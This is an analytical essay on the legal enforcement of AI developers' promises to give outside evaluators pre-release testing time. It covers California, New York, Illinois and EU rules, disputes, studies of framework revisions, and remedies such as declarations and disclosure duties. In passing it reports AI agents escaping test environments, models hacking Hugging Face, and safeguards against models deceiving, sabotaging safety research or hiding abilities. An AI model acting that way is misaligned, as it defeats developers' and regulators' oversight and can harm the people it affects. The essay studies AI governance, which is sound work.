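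SB 53 defines "deploy", which helps with the argument over what counts as a release. A developer deploys a model by making it available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public version that the developer calls experimental, like the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, would count, and a launch to selected companies probably would too.

A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

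The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The evaluator would get none of the money, but it would keep its contract claim for the $60,000 because SB 53 doesn't change existing rights. A customer who lost money might sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other laws. The act doesn't expressly rule that out, though a judge might decide that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

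SB 53 also makes breaches easier to discover. A developer can't use a contract to stop its risk-assessment staff from reporting violations to the attorney general, or punish them for reporting. These rules protect employees, so an outside evaluator with a confidentiality clause probably can't rely on them.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, including the duty to follow the framework, the report on third-party evaluators and the ban on false statements. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

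New York's act differs in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, so a single vague sentence about outside testing is riskier for a developer there. An office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may add reporting requirements, so it could one day ask developers how many days each evaluator had for testing. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private parties no right to sue.

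Illinois has the same penalties and the same bar on private suits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to have a framework and follow it from January 2028. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

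The Illinois auditor doesn't have to test a model. It gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist that it read them on site and take no notes. It must describe any material departure from the act's requirements and the reasons for it. If the framework promised evaluators 21 days of access and the access logs recorded only 2, the auditor should report the difference, even if the model was harmless. The developer has 30 days to publish the report with permitted redactions. Because audits are annual, customers might learn about the shortfall a year after the release.

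This is still the best answer to the problem of proof in any of the state laws. In California, an outsider has to rely on what the developer publishes or on a whistleblower. Illinois also requires developers to publish their summaries, including the one about third-party evaluators, in machine-readable form, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That would make it much easier to count how many models outsiders had tested.

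### What would a breach cost?

Suppose the developer in the running example had put its 21-day promise in its framework and then written in the system card that it had followed the framework. It would have committed two violations, with penalties of up to $2 million in California. From 2028, New York and Illinois could each seek another $4 million if their judges treated the false statement as a second violation. Together, the three states could win at most $10 million.

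If keeping the promise would have delayed the release by 19 days, and each day of delay would have cost $1 million, the developer would still be $9 million better off breaking the law. But if the release date would have been the same, the developer saved only the cost of supporting the tests, which a single $1 million penalty would probably exceed. The state penalties therefore work best when testing would not have delayed the release, which is when damages work worst.

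In all three states, a developer violates the law by failing to follow its framework, even if following it would not have changed the model it released. The penalty could still be lower in that case, because each state ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The developer might also argue that its false statement wasn't "material" if the model was safe, but that argument is probably as weak here as it is in a deception case.

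### The EU's rules on outside evaluators

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce serious risks. The act does not generally require outside evaluators, so developers may do this work themselves.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further, requiring signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer may skip outside evaluation only if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks before they put it on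 the market, as BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes, so the evaluation should normally come before release.

The "similarly safe" exemption comes closer than anything else in these rules to allowing the developer's main excuse. But the developer has to make its case before it relies on the exemption, so clean results from other testers after the release, as in the running example, would come too late.

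Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused in 2025. The Commission fines companies for breaking the act, not the code, so a signatory that skipped outside testing could try to prove that its own evaluation was good enough. However, the Commission considers commitments in the code when it sets a fine.

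The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million, far more than the $19 million it might save by skipping 19 days of tests. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. Fines depend on the infringement's seriousness and duration, so a fine could be lower if the release was unchanged.

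Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission demand access to a model for its own evaluation or order a developer to recall it. The power to demand access is the closest thing to a legal duty to be tested, but the Commission has to ask, and the model will usually already be on sale. The Act gives evaluators and customers no right to damages, although companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office.

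### Has the EU enforced them?

The Commission's first big inquiry concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments. In October 2026 the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Both companies had replied by 24 November (KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

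Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. That matters less for a broken testing promise, because the developer has to meet its duties when it puts the model on the European market. But a launch limited to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1's was, might not count as putting the model on the market there.

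The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test new models? | No | No | No, but auditors check compliance every year from 2028 | Not under the act; yes for signatories of the code, with two exemptions |
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Signatories agree to |
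| Must it report outsiders' involvement? | Yes, publicly | Yes, publicly | Yes, publicly | To the AI Office, not the public |
| Are false statements about compliance illegal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misleading the Commission is |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
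| Can private parties sue? | Not for the penalty; otherwise unclear | No | No | No right to damages under the act |
| Does an unchanged release excuse a breach? | No, but it may lower the penalty | No, but it may lower the penalty | No, but it may lower the penalty | No, but it may lower the fine |

### The incentive to promise less

A cautious lawyer would tell the developer in the running example to leave the 21 days out of its framework, because a more specific promise carries more legal risk. A promise to use outside evaluators "where appropriate" would satisfy SB 53 about as well, and the developer could hardly ever break it, so the developer would face almost no legal risk.

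Anthropic's documents are the usual example. Anthropic has had a *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 2023, and in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher describes a "dual-track system" in which the detailed policy isn't legally binding and the binding document is vague. She says the compliance framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

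The split may protect Anthropic less than it seems to. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the scaling policy quite well. California's attorney general could argue that Anthropic has to follow both documents. Anthropic would probably answer that the law requires one framework and that it has already identified which one. Even if Anthropic won, it could still be liable for false statements about the scaling policy, because the law's ban on such statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

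In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the scaling policy and dropped the policy's central promise, to pause development if the company couldn't meet its own safety standards. Gallagher reports the company's reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". The announcement described the new commitments as difficult but achievable.

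SB 53 is not among these reasons, and Anthropic already had a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. So the February revision is weak evidence that the law made Anthropic promise less. The compliance framework is better evidence, because Anthropic wrote it for the law and, if Gallagher is right, put less in it.

Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks it may be a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to choose good ones. She replies that companies shouldn't write the standards either, and points to accounting, where an expert body under government supervision sets the rules that auditors apply. For outside testing, Ball's approach lets a developer decide whether evaluators get 21 days, 2 days or none, while under Gallagher's somebody else would set a minimum.

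### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at this level the framework requires special safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

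OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card published with the model. OpenAI believed from indirect tests and the judgement of its internal safety group that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

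The critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and according to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already had the world's top scores on benchmarks for autonomous work, so OpenAI couldn't be sure that the new one lacked autonomy. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

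OpenAI's explanation would help a good deal if the state accused it of making a false statement, because SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But the law has no such exemption for failing to follow a framework. On that charge, OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that its reading of the framework was correct, even if it held that reading in good faith.

California's attorney general hasn't had to say which view the state takes. A representative told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. An inquiry could therefore go on for a long time without the public knowing. Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model comes out.

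The allegation concerned safeguards, but a developer could defend a broken testing promise in the same way. If it had promised outside evaluators "adequate time with major new models" in its framework, it could say that two days were adequate or that the model wasn't major.

### Changing the framework instead of breaking it

SB 53 lets a developer remove its testing promise without anyone's permission. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summed up the law as requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

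That rule leaves a gap. Suppose the developer in the running example decides on Monday to cut the 21 days to 2, releases the model on Wednesday, and publishes the new framework three weeks later. It could claim that the new framework was already in force on Wednesday and that it had followed it. The attorney general would answer that the published framework binds the developer until it publishes another. That seems the better reading, since the law requires developers to comply with a framework that they have published. If the developer claimed in its system card on Wednesday that it had followed its framework, it would also mislead readers, who could see only the old version.

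Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how openly developers make such changes. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. Each commitment was sorted into one of nine categories. Six concerned evidence about a model's risks: what the developer tests, what triggers a test, the method, the involvement of third parties, what the developer discloses, and what follows from a result. The other three were governance, security and mitigation. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would have learned of each important change.

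A reader usually wouldn't learn what had changed from the developer's account. In the eight pairs where the developer gave one, it failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. For 134 of these, the account mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. For the other 118, it gave no hint of a change. Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

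Third-party involvement was the smallest category, with 20 changes. Developers had published accounts covering 17 of them, but about 10 of those changes were missing from the accounts or described unclearly. The numbers are too small to show that developers hide changes to outside testing more than other changes, but some went unreported. In 2023 OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. The 2025 version of its framework left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards and published no account of the revision.

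Zhu's figures depend on judgements by one person and several AI models. Claude models did much of the coding and all the repeat checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' ratings agreed well on whether a change was important and on its direction, but much less on whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part. The 64% is therefore less secure than the finding that most changes weakened commitments.

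The study also offers a rough test of whether the new law made developers promise less. Before SB 53 took effect, 78% of the changes in revisions weakened developers' commitments, compared with 72% afterwards. That doesn't support the idea that developers rushed to weaken their frameworks, though the comparison covers only a few companies and leaves out promises they never made. Developers also didn't become more open about their changes, failing to identify 60% of them in their accounts before the law and 67% after it.

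This is less surprising given that SB 53 requires developers to justify a revision but not to list what they changed. The EU code requires a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, but a general description can satisfy that. Signatories also send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Anthropic has published marked-up versions showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

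### Could Washington override the state laws?

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. But in August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to go further than that law by requiring monitoring of models during development and stronger cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The reported proposals don't include outside testing. Darren Kimura, an AI executive, warned that the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals.

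The Trump administration has pushed against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them, and according to Gallagher it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act a week later, and Illinois passed its law that summer.

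An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House needs Congress or the courts to block one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress adopted the March proposal, developers' frameworks would become voluntary again in all three states, and evaluators would have to rely on their own contracts. The wording of the ban would determine whether states could still use their general consumer laws against false testing claims.

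SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreement with a developer is a contract that forbids mentioning CAISI's tests, the developer might be able to leave CAISI out of its public report. If the agreement is only a memorandum of understanding, the developer would have to report CAISI's involvement, though it could still redact details to protect national security.

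## What is gained by a finding of breach that carries no damages?

An evaluator that expects little money from a lawsuit might settle for an official statement that the developer broke its promise. A process-only finding is a ruling or agreed statement that the developer didn't follow the promised procedure. It awards no compensation and doesn't change the release. If the promise was a contract, such a finding is possible even when the release stays the same. It gives customers, investors and regulators a reliable record of the breach, but the developer probably won't change its behavior unless somebody checks what it does with its next model.

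### Who can make such a finding

A court can find a breach without awarding damages by making a declaration, a ruling on the parties' rights that orders nobody to do anything. English judges can do this even if the claimant asks for nothing else, and they accept that people may want a ruling for its own sake. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex* (2008), police had shot dead an unarmed man, James Ashley, in his bedroom. The chief constable admitted negligence and agreed to pay full compensation, but the family also wanted to prove that the shooting was an unlawful assault. The House of Lords let them continue by three votes to two, although winning could not increase their compensation.

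American federal judges can make declarations only about a live dispute, so a judge might refuse to rule on a release that has already happened. The evaluator would have a better chance of getting a ruling if its agreement also covered the developer's next model, because the ruling would then settle what the developer must provide for that model.

An arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides have agreed to obey, can do the same. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, killing a photographer. France later promised New Zealand that it would keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years, but brought both home early. In 1990 arbitrators ruled that France had broken its promise. They didn't order France to send the agents back, because the three years had run out, and they didn't award money, because New Zealand hadn't asked for it. They held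 that publicly condemning France was appropriate satisfaction. An evaluator that complains after the release is in a similar position, since nobody can restore its 19 days of early access. But commercial arbitration is usually confidential, so an evaluator would need the developer's consent to publish the ruling.

Regulators can publish findings too. In May 2026 four Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it trained its early ChatGPT models, but they announced no fine. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) said that the company had launched ChatGPT "without having fully addressed known privacy issues". According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, OpenAI has retired those models and now filters personal information out of its training data. It also agreed to further changes, most of them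 due within three or six months, and to report every quarter until it has made them all. OpenAI made some of the changes before the regulators published their findings, so the investigation may have mattered more than the publication. These regulators also had privacy statutes to enforce, and no comparable law covers a private testing promise.

Finally, the evaluator can publish a notice itself. METR came close to this in April 2025, when it noted in its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model that it had done the work in a relatively short time. This is the cheapest method, but readers may distrust a notice written by one side of a dispute. The developer in the running example could also object that the evaluator has a right to publish its findings about the model, but not its complaints about access.

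### How judges treat a skipped step that made no difference

Judges who review government decisions often hear the argument that a skipped step made no difference to the outcome. Their rules for handling that argument are useful models for deciding what should follow when an AI developer breaks a testing promise, though the rules bind public bodies and not developers.

American judges disregard an agency's harmless errors. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), Woodrow Sanders, a Second World War veteran, had claimed benefits for blindness in one eye, which he blamed on a bazooka explosion. The veterans' department did not properly tell him, as it was required to, what further evidence he needed and who would obtain it. An appeals court presumed that such errors were harmful unless the department proved otherwise. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, holding that the person who challenges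 a decision normally has to show the harm. Sanders lost because he couldn't say what extra evidence a proper notice would have led him to find.

An evaluator would do badly under that rule, unless it could persuade a judge that losing access to the model was itself the harm. Sanders couldn't argue that, because the notice mattered to him only as a way of winning his benefits.

If an agency's error isn't harmless, American judges usually cancel the decision and tell the agency to start again. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a federal appeals court instead sent a decision back to the commission and left its fees in force while it tried again. The commission had spared universities a fee partly because they couldn't pass the cost on, but hadn't explained why a uranium processor with the same difficulty had to pay. The judges weighed the seriousness of the flaw against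 the disruption that cancelling the fees would cause. They thought the commission might be able to justify its choice, and that if it had to refund the fees it might never recover them.

An arbitrator could borrow this approach by leaving the model on sale and ordering the developer to provide the missing 19 days now. This goes further than a process-only finding, but it would place little burden on the developer and might still produce a report.

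In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court made it harder to overturn project approvals because of flawed environmental studies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents said its environmental study should have covered the extra drilling and refining that the line would bring. The court found the study adequate. It added that even a flawed study doesn't necessarily require judges to cancel an approval, at least without reason to believe that the agency might reject the project after a better study. A developer would welcome that rule, because the developer makes the release decision itself, and the clean tests after release suggest that it would have made the same decision if the tests had come first.

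The English rule is stricter in one respect. Under section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act, which the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 inserted, the High Court must refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different. Judges had previously refused a remedy on this ground only when the same outcome was inevitable. They can still grant a remedy for reasons of "exceptional public interest", but they must certify that they are doing so. A judge who applies the section can't even make a formal declaration, but will still explain in the written judgment why the decision was unlawful, which in practice is a process-only finding.

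The Court of Appeal has since made it harder to excuse an unlawful decision on the ground that the outcome would have been the same. Ms Hippolyte, a woman from St Lucia, had applied to stay in Britain under the Windrush Scheme, which helps long-settled Commonwealth families. The Home Secretary rejected her application because she had travelled home too often, without considering whether to make an exception. A judge held that this was unlawful but refused a remedy because he thought it highly likely that she would have been rejected anyway. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2025 because there was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done. Jackson describes this as the first time an appeal court had reversed a judge's refusal of a remedy on this ground, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*.

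According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026), the evidence has to come from the decision-maker, preferably in an early witness statement. It quotes another 2025 judgment, which held that judges shouldn't "try and predict what the public authority might have done". A developer using the same excuse would therefore need evidence such as its internal release records, not just a lawyer's assurance. But the developer controls those records, and its managers will naturally testify that they would have released the model anyway.

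Footnote 7 of *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) supports the opposite view. Someone who sues in an American federal court must normally show that winning would probably remedy the harm they complain of. The footnote, written by Justice Scalia, relaxes that requirement for people who have a procedural right that protects a concrete interest of their own. In his example, someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam can sue if the licensing agency fails to study the environmental effects, without proving that a study would stop or change the dam.

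The wildlife campaigners in *Lujan* lost their case because they had only vague plans to revisit the places abroad where they had seen the endangered animals. The evaluator is much more like the dam's neighbour, since it had a right to 21 days and spent money because of it. A member of the public who only thinks that somebody should test AI models is closer to the campaigners. Even for the neighbour, the footnote provides only standing to sue. Under *Seven County*, the neighbour might prove that the study was inadequate and still fail to stop the dam.

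### The OECD contact points

Since 2000, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a system of findings without penalties. Its guidelines for multinational companies, first published in 1976, cover subjects such as human rights, the environment, disclosure and consumer interests. They are only recommendations, so a company can't be fined for ignoring them. But anyone with an interest in the matter can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, an office that each of the 52 participating governments must set up.

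If several countries are involved, their contact points first agree on which will lead. The lead office decides whether to accept the complaint and, if it does, offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It then publishes a final statement, which may contain recommendations. Some offices also rule on whether the company followed the guidelines. This ruling, called a determination, is very close to a process-only finding. The office may later check whether the company has followed its recommendations.

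According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), people submitted 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record. Contact points closed 56 cases that year, 30 of which they had accepted. Seven ended in agreement. In another seven, the contact point issued a determination, each time against the company. The accepted cases took 29 months on average, compared with the OECD's target of 12 to 14.

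The evidence on whether companies then change is thin and mixed. In 2025 contact points reported following up on their recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations, two had carried out none, and the contact points drew no conclusion about the other two. In 2022 the British contact point found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a Thai company without properly checking alleged abuses in Cambodia. The two sides reached an agreement only after talks resumed in 2025. The finding may have helped, but the three-year gap makes it hard to tell. When the French contact point ruled against the fashion retailer Shein in 2025, the company disputed the analysis, though it had begun writing a sustainability policy while the case was open.

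Campaigners have become somewhat more positive about the OECD complaint system. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* reported that OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that helps people to complain, had studied 250 complaints from the system's first 15 years and found that companies were almost never held accountable. OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) says that many complaints have since contributed to compensation or other remedies and to changes in business practice. OECD Watch still concludes that voluntary standards aren't enough and wants binding laws.

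The OECD counts AI companies in its information and communication sector, which drew 13 complaints in 2025, but it is not clear whether any of them concerned a frontier model developer. A case against Uber comes closer to AI than most, because the Dutch contact point criticised how the company used algorithms to block drivers from its app. In 2026 the OECD published guidance on how companies should manage the risks of developing and using AI. The Australian National Contact Point calls it the most comprehensive available (*OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). A contact point could use the guidance to judge a developer's conduct, though it would still have to decide whether breaking a testing promise was a failure to manage risk.

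The evaluator in the running example could try this route. Of the complaints they closed in 2025, contact points had accepted 86% of those from non-governmental organisations and 39% of those from individuals. But most leading developers are American, and the contact point in a company's home country usually takes the lead. The American office has traditionally mediated without ruling on who was right, and only seven contact points worldwide have issued a determination in the last three years.

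A developer would also argue that this is a private contract dispute. The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) shows how that argument can succeed. A dismissed manager in the Philippines had asked for "public accountability through AusNCP findings" against three companies. The examiner rejected his complaint, partly because he had taken the same events to 14 other bodies that were better placed to deal with them, and the examiner did not name the companies. An evaluator that had already sued for its $60,000 might be rejected for the same reason.

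| Route to a finding | Can the developer prevent it? | Will the public see it? | Main difficulty for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court declaration | No | Yes | Cost; American federal judges need a live dispute |
| Arbitrator's ruling | Yes, unless it has agreed to arbitration | Only if both sides agree | Getting the developer's consent |
| Regulator's report | No | Usually | The developer must have broken a law that the regulator enforces |
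| OECD contact point | No, but the office may decline to rule | Yes | A wait of about 29 months |
| Evaluator's own notice | Perhaps, with a confidentiality clause | Yes | Readers may doubt it, and the evaluator may lose future access |

### The case for a bare finding

The best reason to want findings of breach without damages is that disputes over testing promises now go unresolved. Nolan reported that when UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments, the company told Fortune it was fulfilling them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that when a developer refuses to give AISI early access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. A series of findings would at least let outsiders count the breaches.

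A finding of breach is also quick to make. In the running example, an arbitrator would need little more than the agreement, the access logs and the release date, and could probably decide within days. Calculating damages takes longer, because the parties will argue about which tests the evaluator can reuse and whether the missing testing would have found anything.

Judges have good reason to avoid that last question. In *John v Rees* (1969), a dispute within a local Labour Party, the English judge Robert Megarry warned against skipping a hearing because the result seems obvious. He had seen too many "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". An outside evaluation of an AI model could also give an unexpected result, even if other testers have passed the model.

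A finding may also make later legal action easier. Suppose the developer again tells investors that outside testers get three weeks with every new model. After a published ruling, its executives could hardly say they didn't know this was false, which would help investors prove intent. State attorneys general could use the ruling in the same way. A finding without damages could therefore eventually cost the developer a lot of money, but only if it keeps making the claim.

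### The case against

A finding of breach posted on an arbitrator's website won't deter a developer that stands to gain $19 million from an earlier release. But when the tests wouldn't have delayed the release, skipping them saves the developer so little that some bad publicity might be enough to persuade it to run them.

A finding of breach can also make the release look legitimate. Most people who read that an arbitrator awarded nothing and left the model on sale would conclude that no harm was done. The International Court of Justice reached a similar outcome in 2010, when it found that Uruguay had breached a treaty by approving pulp mills on a shared river without first notifying Argentina. The court did not find that the working mill had polluted the river, and it refused to have the mill dismantled because it considered the finding of breach a sufficient remedy. The finding may still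 have had some value, because the two countries agreed later that year to monitor the river together.

Wrongdoers can also accept a finding but refuse to pay, on the ground that the wrong did not change the outcome. In March 2024 the UK's parliamentary ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to write to women born in the 1950s about a rise in their state pension age, and recommended compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each. That December ministers apologised for the delay but refused to pay, arguing that most of the women already knew about the rise and that earlier letters would have made little difference.

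Rost says that holding someone accountable requires information about what they did, a body to which they must justify it, and consequences if the justification fails. In his assessment, voluntary commitments by AI developers currently meet none of these conditions. A process-only finding would provide the information, and the developer would have to explain itself to avoid a ruling against it, but there would be almost no consequences.

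Such a finding seems worth having as long as it doesn't replace a better remedy. If a developer offered to accept findings in return for the evaluator giving up all claims to damages, the evaluator in the running example would be trading a probable $60,000 for a published one-paragraph finding. It might still accept, since suing could cost more than that. A government body with only a non-binding memorandum would give up nothing, because it has no claim to damages.

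### A model finding for the running example

A good finding should make it hard for the developer to present the ruling as an acquittal. For the running example it could read:

> The developer promised the evaluator 21 days with a near-final version of the model before release but provided only 2. The evaluator did not agree to a shorter period, and nothing in the agreement allowed one, so the developer broke its promise. Nobody can now establish what the evaluator would have found in the other 19 days, but this finding does not depend on that. Other testers examined the model after release and found nothing that would have delayed the release. Their results do not excuse the breach, and this finding does not certify that the model is safe. It awards no money and does not affect the release, but the evaluator may still claim its wasted costs.

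The developer would probably object most to the sentence about certifying safety and ask to replace it with a statement that the breach caused no harm. The evaluator should refuse, because the arbitrator would be guessing at something the finding leaves open, and because the breach did cost the evaluator $60,000.

The developer might reasonably ask that the finding include its reasons for cutting the evaluators' access short, so that readers could judge them. Ending access because of a security problem with the near-final version, for instance, would look quite different from ending it to beat a rival to release, even if the agreement allowed neither.

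The agreement in the running example doesn't name anyone to make this finding, so the evaluator would have to ask a court for a declaration or persuade the developer to accept an arbitrator after the dispute has begun.

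## Would a duty to disclose do more than a penalty?

A court or an arbitrator can find a breach only after someone complains. A duty to disclose would make the developer report, on the day of release, how much testing outsiders had done. Disclosure would probably help customers more than a penalty when testing wouldn't have changed the release. Customers would get the facts while choosing a model, and nobody would have to guess what the missing tests might have found. But drug companies and researchers have long had similar duties, and many ignored them when nobody enforced them. A disclosure duty therefore needs its own penalty for developers that fail to report or lie.

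### Three ways to write the duty

Under routine disclosure, every developer would publish the same facts with every new model: who tested it, which version they had, for how many days, and what access they were due or asked for but didn't get. The developer in the running example would have to name the evaluator and write something like this:

> We gave the evaluator 2 days to test a near-final version of this model before release, although our agreement promised 21. The evaluator did not finish its tests.

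Under a duty to disclose, a developer that had promised nothing would fill in the same form as one that had made promises, and any developer that had used no outside testers would have to say so.

"Comply or explain" is the approach Britain has taken to company boards since the 1990s. A listed company can depart from the Corporate Governance Code, for example by letting its chief executive also chair the board, if it explains why. For AI testing, the standard could be the developer's own promise or a number of days set by a regulator. The developer in the running example would have to choose between two explanations, depending on the facts:

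> We promised 21 days of outside testing and provided 2. The near-final version was ready only two days before our launch date, and we decided to keep the date.

> We promised 21 days of outside testing and provided 2. A near-final version was ready three weeks before launch, but we did not give the evaluator access to it.

If the developer gave the first explanation, it could no longer argue that the release date would have been the same. If it gave the second, it would have no excuse for the breach. It would have to choose between them on launch day, before it knew which would help it more in court.

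Corrective disclosure comes last, when an authority has found that the developer misled people. The best-known American example is Listerine mouthwash, which its maker had advertised for decades as a defence against colds. In *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977), a federal appeals court upheld an order making the company state in its next $10 million of advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds. The judges removed the opening words, "Contrary to prior advertising", because they thought the correction would work without a confession. A similar order in the running example might require this notice wherever the developer had advertised the testing:

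> The independent evaluator that tested this model before release had 2 days, not the 21 we had agreed to give it, and did not finish its tests.

Disclosure comes too late for customers who have already chosen the model. It also may not change what people already believe. Researchers found that many Listerine users still believed the brand's old claim after its corrective advertisements had run.

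### Why it suits an unchanged release

Most claims for money require proof of a loss, and patients hurt by a later attack would also have to show what the missing tests would have found. A routine disclosure requires only the access log. The developer would have to publish the same three sentences whether the model turned out to be safe or dangerous, so it could not defend itself by arguing that testing would not have changed the release.

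Disclosing how long an evaluation lasted also lets readers judge for themselves how much weight to give a clean result. A report that an evaluator found nothing wrong means much less after 2 days of testing than after 21.

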